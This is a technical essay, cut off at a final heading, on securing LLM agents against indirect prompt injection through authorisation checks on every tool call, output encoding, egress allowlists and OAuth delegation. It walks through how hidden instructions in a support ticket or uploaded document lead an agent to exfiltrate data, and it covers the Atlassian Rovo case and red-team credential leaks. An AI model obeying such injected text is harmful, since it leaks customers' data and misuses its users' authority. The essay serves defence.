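# Complete mediation, output encoding and egress allowlisting for LLM agents

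## How an injected instruction becomes an action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, over several steps. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone other than the agent's user or operator places an instruction in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent acts on it. Developers train models to resist these attacks, with growing success. Three controls from older software security work whether or not the model resists. Complete mediation means that software checks every access to every protected object for authority, with no way to bypass the check. For an agent, the server authorises each action against the identity of the person or service behind it. Output encoding transforms the model's text so that the program interpreting it, often a browser, treats all of it as data.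 An egress allowlist blocks all outbound network connections except those to listed destinations.

### One stream of text

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. An agent needs tools because a language model can only produce text. To find the status of an order, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the order lookup and an order number. Ordinary software then executes the call and returns the result to the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for the agents in its experiments at Google DeepMind: run the model on everything accumulated so far,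 extract the tool call, execute it, append the result to the input, and repeat.

The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and the content of fetched pages as a single sequence, so its input includes text from strangers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, by analogy with SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, where the attacker never talks to the model but leaves text where the model is likely to retrieve it.

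The defence against prompt injection has to sit in a different place from the defence against SQL injection. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the query apart from the values a user typed, so the database engine never interprets a value as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, points out that an LLM has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens before it, and instructions are tokens like any others. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

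Developers use role tags to mark each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. By convention, tool output may inform the model but carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well these tags work. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The model's internal representation of the role therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tag. That case study used one open-weight model, but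 others showed the same pattern. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

### A hostile ticket

Suppose a shop runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets and can look up orders, issue refunds, send email and fetch web pages. A member of staff reads the agent's replies in a browser. A ticket arrives with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but it also contains an instruction for the agent to collect other customers' data and send it out. The staff member may never see that instruction, because an attacker can hide it, for example as white text on a white background (Microsoft, 2025).

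The ticket's author only needs to be able to write to the shop, and doesn't need a password or malware. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer was enough to steer a bank's assistant. Attackers have also tried this outside tests. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

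For the shop to lose its customers' data, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The agent reads the text. A staff member asks it to deal with the morning's tickets, and the software adds the hostile one to the model's input.
2. The model adopts the instruction. From here on its output serves the ticket's author.
3. The model proposes a call, for instance a search for every order of the past week. So far this is only text.
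4. The call executes. Ordinary software runs the search and returns names and addresses, which join the stream. The model can now propose a further call that sends them somewhere.
5. Another program interprets the output. The agent's reply lands in the staff member's browser, and a browser treats certain strings as things to do, such as an image to load from a stranger's server.
6. The data leaves, whether in an email, in a request for a web page, or in the browser's request for that image.

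Complete mediation breaks the chain between proposal and execution. Before running the search, the server checks whether the person the agent is working for may see those orders, and rejects the search if not. This check blocks less when that person is a staff member, who may well have the right to see every order in the shop. Output encoding stops the attack when the browser interprets the reply, because the browser displays an image reference as text instead of loading the image. An egress allowlist stops it when the agent tries to fetch a page from an unlisted server, by preventing the connection from opening.

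None of the three controls stops the model from reading the injected instruction or adopting it, so the model can still write the staff member a false summary of the ticket.

The controls also can't replace one another. An email leaves through the shop's own mail service, which any usable allowlist has to include, so only a check on the call itself can verify the recipient. The staff member's browser runs on a different machine from the agent, so an allowlist on the agent's server doesn't cover its traffic. A fraudulent refund moves money without any data leaving. Microsoft also lists covert channels, which are hard for all three controls to handle. If an attacker can observe some effect of a tool call, the agent leaks one bit by making the call or not making it.

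*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the chain into seven stages, including persistence in the agent's memory and spread to other users, and presents this model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". The six links in the shop example are also a guide, since their order can vary and a short attack skips some of them.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) contains the closest published parallel to the shop. It compares an agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes lie and that some of the lies will succeed, so other systems limit how much a customer can get back, whatever the worker believes.

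### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before LLM agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers wanted a compiler to record statistics about how people used the programming language, so they gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the company lost its billing information.

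Hardy has trouble blaming any one part of the system. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Teaching the compiler to refuse the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and could not state which it meant to use for a particular write. Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a token that both identifies one file and authorises writing to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

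The operating system in this story did check authority, but it checked the compiler's when it should have checked the user's. How well a check on every call works therefore depends on whose permissions it looks up.

The support agent is a deputy in this sense. It holds the shop's authority over every order, and it takes requests from the staff and, through the text it reads, from anyone who writes a ticket. Its problem is worse than that of Hardy's compiler, which was confused at one point in its code that a programmer could find and repair. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", because any text it reads might confuse it. The fix therefore has to go in whatever receives the agent's requests.

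### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's quick test for whether an agent is exposed to data theft is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the requested data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and notes that the vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the channel through which the data left.

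The shop's agent can access private order records, reads untrusted tickets, and can send data outside through email, web pages and the browser. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal to forbid any agent from combining all three capabilities, and concedes that this would make agents less useful. It would severely limit a support agent, which needs to read tickets and look up orders to do its job. The shop can instead restrict the third capability, for example by letting the agent send email only to approved recipients.

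The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover wrongful refunds. An agent can issue one with only a hostile ticket and a refund tool, without access to private data. OpenAI's vocabulary is broader and probably better for a shop reviewing its tools. In its terms, an attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

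### What "deterministic" does and does not promise

Authorisation checks, output encoding and egress allowlists are deterministic controls, meaning that ordinary code makes each decision using only the call, the policy and the recorded state, not a model's judgement. The policy specifies which calls the agent may make, with which arguments, and for which identity and task. The same call under the same policy and state always gets the same decision, however persuasive the injected instruction is.

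Microsoft uses "deterministic" in a stronger sense, for a defence that can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed. A filter can meet the first definition without meeting this one. Suppose the shop scans outgoing emails and blocks any that contain a phrase from a list of suspicious ones. The filter is deterministic by the first definition, because ordinary code does the scanning without a model and the same email always gets the same verdict. But it guarantees only that the listed phrases will not get through, and it is easy to get round by wording the email differently. Scanning incoming tickets for known attack phrases has the same weakness, and David C warns against it because an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase.

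The weaker definition is more useful because it separates two properties that people often confuse, whether a check gives repeatable answers and whether it checks the right thing. A refund cap compares two numbers, so an attacker can't get a refund of 5,000 past a cap of 50 by rewording the request. A phrase filter is also repeatable, but it checks wording, which the attacker controls. Many checks fall between these two. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran 33 working attack variants against several deterministic monitors. A monitor with naive argument checks let 18 through, and another that tied each call to what the user's task required let through one, though both were ordinary code with no model in the loop.

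Model-based defences have a different weakness, in that their failure rate depends on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can bypass defences that rely on the model or on a detector by adapting to them, including many defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Models have improved since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers hijacked browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 in none of 129 test scenarios. But in November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues tested models that had looked robust against human attackers, using a swarm of attacking agents that shared notes as they searched, and the swarm found injections that worked. Every target's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's protections outside the model,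 and their attacks asked only for a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, so the result shows how readily the models follow injected instructions but gives little indication of how much damage a deployed product would suffer. It does suggest that a model's good score against one attacker won't hold against a more capable one.

Controls outside the model are not yet proven either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem", which sums up the case for such controls. But it also criticizes their designers for testing them mostly on fixed sets of attacks, as the designers of the broken detectors did.

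### What a red team found in 2026

Deployed agents often lack these controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published by its AI red team (in-house attackers) in July 2026, covers six months of assessing agents, from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The team repeatedly found four failures: no access control on the agent, tools that allowed arbitrary code to run, no control over outbound connections, and passwords or tokens stored in plain text where the agent could read them. The post gives no counts, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

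The most common defence the team met was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the inputs or outputs. The team routinely bypassed both. Lists of permitted commands also gave limited protection because they check a command's name but not the code it downloads, a weakness similar to the phrase filter's. A coding agent, for example, needs permission to install software packages, and a package can run any code its author chooses during installation.

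Where an agent's operators tightly enforced outbound restrictions, the network blocked the direct route. The attackers then had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained credentials in some cases, because the model had access to them and the attackers got the agent to display them in the chat window.

In the most common failure, several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone with access to the internal network, so a colleague without permission to open a file could request it through an agent that had permission. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it the same permissions as the user who invokes it.

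## Complete mediation of tool calls

If a colleague can read a forbidden file through somebody else's agent, no software is checking the colleague's own authority to read it. Complete mediation, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975, rules out such unchecked access.

Complete mediation applies during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Stored decisions are also suspect, because a person's authority may change after the system saves them.

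In the shop, the protected objects include the orders, refunds and outgoing email, as well as easily forgotten ones such as the agent's long-term memory and the queue that retries failed calls overnight. If that queue replays a refund without a fresh check, the shop has an unmediated path, even if the first attempt was checked. To identify the source of a request, the server has to take the staff member's identity from the login session rather than from a name inside the tool call, because the model wrote that name, possibly following instructions from a ticket's author.

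### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had described a component to make these checks. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and write their own programs for it. Computers then restricted the memory that ordinary programs could access but let the operating system run largely unchecked, and its service routines usually couldn't tell who had called them. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks each reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user may do. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file doesn't allow writing to it.

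Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test.

An agent that can edit its own policy file can grant itself any permission, so the first requirement is that the agent cannot change the policy or the code that checks tool calls against it. This is harder to ensure for coding agents, because their settings may be in the same folder as the code they edit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run an organisation's software. One of its rules stops agents from changing the programs in the part of the cluster where the agents run.

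Anderson applied the second requirement to the operating system as well as to users' programs. In an agent system, the equivalents of the operating system are the trusted components around the agent, such as the scheduler, the retry queue and the support engineer's debugging page. All of these can act on orders, so they need the check too.

The size requirement rules out a language model as the monitor. Anderson thought nobody could validate the operating systems of 1972, which had more than 100,000 instructions, and a model with billions of parameters is much harder to validate. A second model that checks the first one's calls may catch many attacks, but nobody can show that it catches all of them.

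A reference monitor enforces a policy, but somebody has to write a good one. If the shop's policy lets every member of staff refund any amount, even a perfect monitor will approve a £5,000 refund.

### Measures that people confuse with it

Complete mediation depends on authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authentication alone is not enough, because a staff member who has logged in correctly may still have no right to refund a particular order.

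Least privilege means giving each person and program only the authority the job needs. It limits what the policy permits, while complete mediation requires that every access be checked against the policy. The shop could have either one without the other if it wrote a strict policy that the debugging page bypassed, or checked every call against a policy that permitted everything.

Input filtering inspects the text that reaches the model for signs of attack. A check on the tool call inspects the proposed action regardless of what prompted it, so it can also catch mistakes when there is no attacker. For example, if the model misreads an order and proposes a refund ten times too large, a refund cap can block it even though the input contains no attack for a filter to detect.

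A rule in the prompt, such as "never refund more than £50", reaches the model in the same stream of text as the hostile ticket. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions and treat refusal by default as the real control. Prompt rules are still worth writing because they prevent accidental mistakes and reduce the time an agent wastes proposing refunds that the server refuses.

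### Where the check can sit

A designer can put the rule about refunds in several places, which the table lists in order from the model to the data. A gateway is a server that the agent's calls pass through on the way to its tools, and a tool server is the program that carries out a particular tool's calls.

| Place | What the decision can draw on | Paths that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Whatever the model makes of the text | Any text that persuades the model; ordinary model error |
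| The agent's own code | The proposed call, the user's request and the conversation | Programs started through a shell tool; other software with the same credentials; a hijacked agent process |
| A gateway | The call, its arguments and the identity attached to it | Direct connections to a tool or database; tools built into the agent; anything a tool does after approval |
| The tool server | The call and the records that the tool handles | Other tools that reach the same records; direct connections to the database |
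| The protected resource | The operation itself and the identity on the connection | Copies held elsewhere, such as exports, backups and the agent's memory; administrators' accounts |

Checks closer to the data cover more paths but have less context. The order database receives every query, whichever tool sent it, but has no record that the staff member asked about only one late parcel. A policy tied to the user's task usually has to be enforced closer to the agent, so a careful design has more than one check.

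Podala Narasimha combines a gateway with a check at the resource. Network rules leave the agent with no direct route to the cluster's API server, the program that accepts every change to the cluster, so all changes go through tool servers behind the gateway. A second check runs inside the API server, so it still applies if an attacker steals a token and calls the API server directly. This check can also inspect the content of a request. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can't, for example, allow changes to the number of running copies of a program while forbidding a reduction to zero.

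The paper presents a design without measurements, and its printed example has a gap. The second check applies only when the username on the request belongs to an agent. But the paper also suggests that an agent acting for a person should impersonate that person, so that the person's permissions apply. Kubernetes would then process the request under the person's username. Although the check is at the resource, it would skip the request because the condition that triggers it is too narrow.

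*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends putting authorisation in the downstream systems that tools act on, rather than relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. It names complete mediation as the principle to enforce. The guidance defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from bad model output, whether the cause is an injected instruction, a hallucination, a hostile peer agent or something else. A downstream check applies regardless of the cause and covers every tool that leads to the resource, including tools installed later.

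OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages. An injected instruction makes the assistant forward sensitive mail to an attacker. OWASP offers three remedies: a plugin that can only read, a login to the mail service with read-only rights, or a person who reviews every message before it is sent. The read-only login looks the most dependable because the mail service enforces the restriction on every plugin that uses that login. A read-only plugin helps only until somebody adds another plugin that can send, and a busy reviewer may approve messages without reading them.

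OWASP also warns about tools that serve one user but connect through a generic, highly privileged account. With such an account, the order database would allow every query, whichever user the tool was serving.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to settle the complaint about the late parcel, and the model proposes a refund of £18 on order 1047. The shop's check runs in the server that handles refunds, which is the only program that can reach the payment service. The server works through six steps.

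1. Parse. The server reads the model's output as a structured call and compares it with the definition of the refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount. It refuses a call with an unknown tool name, an extra field or the same field twice. A repeated field is dangerous because the checking code might read the first value while the payment code reads the second.
2. Authenticate. The server takes the calling identity, meaning the authenticated person or service behind the call, from the login session. It ignores any identity that the model has written into the call.
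3. Normalise the arguments. "18", "18.00" and "£18" all become 1,800 pence, and the order number becomes the internal identifier of one record. Otherwise a rule written for one spelling of a value could miss another. File paths and web addresses need this step even more, because many different strings can lead to the same place.
4. Evaluate the policy. The server looks up whether this staff member may refund this order and whether the amount is within the £50 cap. It also subtracts earlier refunds from what the customer paid, to make sure that enough remains.
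5. Execute exactly what the policy approved. The server sends the payment service the normalised values. If it forwarded the model's original text, the payment service would have to parse that text again and might arrive at a different amount.
6. Log. The server records the identity, the normalised arguments, the version of the policy, the decision and the outcome. It records refusals too. It writes down an approval before the money moves, so that a crash can't leave a refund without a record.

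The cap limits what a hostile ticket can obtain, but a £40 refund on the attacker's own order may still pass. The staff member has the right to grant that refund, and the policy does not check whether they wanted to.

The log can't stop a bad refund that the policy permits. OWASP lists logging among the measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. To be useful afterwards, the log has to connect the call and its result to what led to them. Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace that links the original request, the model's output, the tool call and any human approval, which would let the shop trace a refund back to the ticket that caused it.

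### When a step fails

Default deny means the server executes a call only if every step finishes and the policy explicitly permits it. The server refuses the call if an argument is unreadable, no rule covers the call or the policy service doesn't respond.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a shop forgets to permit something that staff need, somebody complains the same day. If it works from a list of forbidden actions and leaves one out, nobody notices, because ordinary work rarely involves trying forbidden things. This matters whenever a developer gives the agent a new tool, because under default deny the agent can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule permitting it.

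A single line of configuration often determines whether calls go through when the policy check fails. In Podala Narasimha's example, the API server rejects a request if it can't evaluate the rule. With this setting, refunds stop whenever the policy service breaks down. Operators will feel pressure to let calls through during an outage, but then an attacker could bypass the policy service by overloading it. Sending refunds to a person until the service recovers is slower but safer.

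Default deny doesn't determine what to do when the payment service receives an approved refund but doesn't respond. The refund may already have gone through, so a simple retry could pay the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each approved refund a unique number, so that the payment service ignores any number it has already processed.

Unlike most software, an agent may respond to a refused tool call by trying another way to finish the task, because the refusal goes back into the model's input as a tool result. The agent can therefore find an unchecked path by accident, even when no attacker is directing it.

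### Hard cases

Agents often work for long stretches, which makes stored approvals risky. Suppose a staff member starts a long job at ten o'clock and loses the right to issue refunds at eleven. If the server keeps approvals for a working day, the agent can continue issuing refunds until evening. The server can check the person's rights on every call, or it can discard stored approvals whenever anyone's rights change. Letting approvals expire after five minutes takes less work, but it leaves a five-minute gap that the shop should state openly. None of these options removes the order records that the agent has already read. These remain in the model's input and perhaps in its long-term memory, so the shop has to treat that memory as a protected object and either clear it or check access to it.

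Mediation can also fail when something changes between the check and the action. Suppose a customer has paid £40 and the agent sends two refund calls for £40 at the same moment. The server checks both before either payment goes through, finds £40 available each time, and pays out £80. The server can prevent this by checking and updating the refundable balance in a single indivisible operation, so that the second call has to wait and is then rejected because nothing is left to refund.

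Human approval can go wrong in the same way. If a staff member approves "draft 12" and the agent then rewrites it, the mail service sends text that nobody reviewed. The approval has to apply to the exact recipient and wording, and any edit has to cancel it. Tools can also change. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes a hostile server that alters its tool descriptions or responses at any time. A policy that approves a tool by name cannot stop an outside server from later changing what that tool does.

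Complete mediation is hardest to apply to shell tools. A shell runs whatever command it receives, so a single tool call can trigger hundreds of actions. A check on the call can't reliably determine from the code which files it will open or where it will connect. NVIDIA's attackers exploited this weakness in lists of permitted commands. OWASP advises developers to replace open-ended tools with narrow ones. For example, an agent that needs to save its output should get a file-writing tool rather than a shell, which can also do almost anything else.

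A coding agent can't do its job with narrow tools alone, so the operating system or sandbox has to check each file access and connection below the shell. This is close to Anderson's original design, which checked a program's references as it ran rather than predicting them from its text. Podala Narasimha's sandbox for generated code has no credentials, a read-only file system and normally no access to outside networks. The code can run any command, but most of the damaging ones lack the access they need.

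Batch calls also hide many actions, but software can count them. If the agent asks to refund 200 orders in one call, the server has to check each order separately, because the right to refund one order doesn't imply the right to refund another. It also has to check the total, because 200 refunds of £50 come to £10,000 even though each is within the cap. A daily limit on the total closes this gap and also covers an agent that makes 200 separate calls. The shop has to decide what happens if one order in the batch fails. Refusing the whole batch is easier to reason about, but it delays 199 legitimate refunds.

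The last difficulty is that a second tool may reach the same resource. The shop may restrict the order lookup tool and forget that a reporting tool reads the same table. OWASP describes how this happens when a developer tries a plugin, replaces it with a better one, and leaves the old one available to the agent. Administrators face the same problem when they switch off a product feature, because other features may use the same underlying capability.

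### The Atlassian Rovo case

Rovo is an AI assistant for the software company Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks work as tickets, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. In August 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published an attack on Rovo in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. In the attack, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to a web address on the attacker's server, and opens that address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's logs. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the leak.

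Atlassian let organisations turn off Rovo's web search, but PromptArmor reports that the attack still worked with search turned off. The setting left Rovo with its tool for opening pages, which also sends requests to outside servers. That tool had no protection against addresses that the agent had put together itself.

The checks on reading appear to have worked. Rovo follows the permissions of the signed-in user, so the attacker obtained only data that the user could already open (The Hacker News, 2026). No check covered the request that carried the data out. The Hacker News also questions PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", since the user has to supply the document and make a request. The narrower claim is that nobody has to approve sending the data. PromptArmor is the only source for the finding about the switch.

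Data can leave Rovo through more than one tool. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports a separate flaw found by another firm, Varonis. A link could load instructions into Rovo, so one click by a signed-in user started the attack. The data left through Rovo's research agent, which can browse arbitrary websites. PromptArmor also observed that Rovo displays images from web addresses in its replies, which could let data out too, though it didn't demonstrate a full attack by that route. An organisation that wants Rovo to have no contact with outside servers would need a rule covering all of these routes, which is easier to enforce on the network than tool by tool.

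Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July. Its response to PromptArmor is less clear. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May, received a case number and thanks, wrote again in June and July, and published on 5 August after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News found no update to the report as of 8 August, and Atlassian appears not to have replied to it publicly since then. Neither firm's disclosure makes clear whether the July fix affected attacks through uploaded documents.

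Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* now describes a broader control, a "Web access" switch that governs whether Rovo can open public pages. A separate "Web search" switch works only when web access is on. If the "Web access" switch removes the page-opening tool, it closes the gap that PromptArmor found. The page is undated and doesn't mention PromptArmor's report, so it doesn't confirm a fix. Atlassian also warns that turning off web access may not block connected tools.

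Similarly, according to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise*, blocking Rovo in one Jira product doesn't remove shared features such as its search and chat. They stay available as long as any other Jira product on the same site has Rovo on.

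## Whose permissions a tool call uses

Rovo read data with the signed-in user's permissions, so PromptArmor's attack could reach only what that user could already open. If Atlassian had connected Rovo to Jira through an administrator's account, the same checks would have approved a search of every ticket in the company, because they would have checked the administrator's permissions instead of the user's.

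### Three ways to connect the support agent

Suppose the shop divides its orders between three regions, North, South and West. A staff member on the northern desk may read northern orders and refund up to £50, while supervisors may refund up to £500 in any region.

The simplest way to connect the agent to the order system is through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Everyone who uses the agent shares the account, so it needs the rights of the most senior user, in this case a supervisor. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get it working. But such a key gives broad access to a service and doesn't prove who is using it.

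Alternatively, the agent can use the staff member's delegated rights. Its software proves to the order server that the agent is working for that person, and the server applies that person's limits.

The shop can also give the agent its own grant, and permit a call only if both the grant and the staff member's rights allow it. Suppose the grant covers all three regions, but only orders from the past 90 days and refunds up to £20. If U is the set of calls the staff member may make and G is the set the grant allows, the server permits only the calls in both, U ∩ G.

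The table shows what an injected instruction can do under each design when the northern staff member opens the ticket.

| | Service account | Staff member's rights (U) | Intersection (U ∩ G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | North, South, West | North | North |
| Orders it can read | All 60,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 from the past 90 days |
| Largest refund | £500 | £50 | £20 |
| Refund of £400 on a southern order | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
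| Refund of £45 on a recent northern order | Permitted | Permitted | Refused |
| Refund of £18 on a recent northern order | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The grant is useful because people hold many rights that they rarely use and an agent doesn't need. However, it also prevents the agent from looking up last year's order, which the staff member could open by hand. The grant is the same for every task, but the shop could narrow it further for a particular request.

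Some developers keep the service account and have the agent's code filter results by user. This is weaker than delegation because the order system still answers unfiltered requests from any program that uses the account.

Delegation can also go wrong if the agent logs in as the staff member. The limits are then correct, but the log records the agent's refunds as the staff member's, and nobody can later tell which of them issued a refund. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies also recommends a distinct identity for every agent, and warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can look legitimate in audit logs. Each log entry therefore needs to name both the staff member and the agent.

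### How a token carries the user's identity

To delegate, the staff member has to give the agent some authority without giving it a password. The usual standard for this is OAuth, in which an authorisation server issues the agent's software an access token, a credential that the order server can verify. The token either contains the following facts in signed form or refers to a record of them:

- the user, whose rights apply (here the staff member);
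- the client, meaning the software that is using the token (the support agent);
- the audience, meaning the service that should accept the token (the order server);
- the scope, meaning the kinds of action it covers, such as reading orders or issuing refunds.

A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The agent's software contacts the order server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the location of the authorisation server it trusts.
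2. The software opens the staff member's browser at the authorisation server, with a request that names the order server and the scopes it wants.
3. The staff member logs in and approves. The password goes from the browser to the authorisation server, so the agent never handles it.
4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser. The software exchanges the code for a token, and proves with a secret it created earlier that it is the program that started the process.
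5. The software attaches the token to every request it sends to the order server. The model writes only the tool's name and arguments.
6. The order server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and that the scope covers refunds. It then looks up whether this staff member may refund this order.

The lookup at the end is necessary because scopes are usually coarse. A scope for issuing refunds doesn't specify a region or an amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request more specific permissions.

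This exchange doesn't rely on the model to identify the user. If a developer added a "requested by" argument to the refund tool and the server used it to look up the refund limit, malicious instructions in a ticket could get the model to enter a supervisor's name, raising the limit from £50 to £500.

Less obvious identifiers carry the same risk. A tool server that keeps a shopping cart between calls may give the agent a cart number, which the agent later passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating such a number as proof of identity. It recommends storing each cart under a key that combines the cart number with a user ID from the verified token. The model can then choose among its own user's carts, but a lookup with another customer's cart number returns nothing.

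The token should also stay out of the model's input, since NVIDIA's red team got agents to display credentials they could read. A small separate program can hold the token and add it to outgoing requests. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key, for instance with the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession extension, so that a thief also needs the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These measures address theft, but an attacker who injects an instruction doesn't need to steal the token, because the agent's own software will use the right token and key for the call.

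### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) rules affect how often identity reaches the tool server. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, builds on the OAuth 2.1 draft. The agent's software acts as the OAuth client, and the tool server acts as the service that accepts tokens.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a product can support the protocol without checking anyone's permissions. MCP's authorisation rules apply only to servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the agent through standard input and output takes its credentials from that machine's environment instead.

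Where the rules do apply, the client must send a token with every request and may not put it in the web address. It must name the tool server it wants to use, both when it asks for approval and when it collects the token, as the Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707) describes. The tool server must reject any token that an authorisation server didn't issue specifically for it. Protected Resource Metadata (RFC 9728) covers how the client finds the right authorisation server.

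An MCP deployment can span several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), so an agent with many tools may deal with several authorisation servers, one of which could be hostile. The client therefore has to record which authorisation server it is using and check that the name in the reply matches, as specified in Issuer Identification (RFC 9207). Otherwise, the hostile server could trick the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. However, authorisation servers don't yet have to include their name. If the name is missing and the server has not advertised that it includes it, the client proceeds.

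When a token's scopes don't cover a call, the server should refuse it and list the scopes it needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers those scopes and all the ones it requested before. Injected instructions in a ticket can therefore make a consent screen appear for the staff member, and if the staff member approves, the agent has more authority until the token expires. NIST warns that people who see too many of these requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and compares this with attackers who send login prompts until somebody accepts one. A fixed grant to the agent limits the damage, because the staff member's approval can't extend it.

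Companies can also reduce the number of consent screens with Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol. A post on the protocol's blog announces that the extension is stable and that its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. The company's identity provider, the system that staff already log in to, controls who can use which tool servers. It issues a short-lived signed statement, which the tool server's authorisation server exchanges for an access token. According to the login software vendor WorkOS, the statement specifies the user, client, server and scopes.

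This gives administrators one policy and one audit trail, and makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But when an employee first logs in, the tool servers an administrator has approved for them connect automatically. An attacker who injects an instruction may then gain access to tools the employee has never opened, so it is more important to give the agent narrow permissions.

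### The next service along

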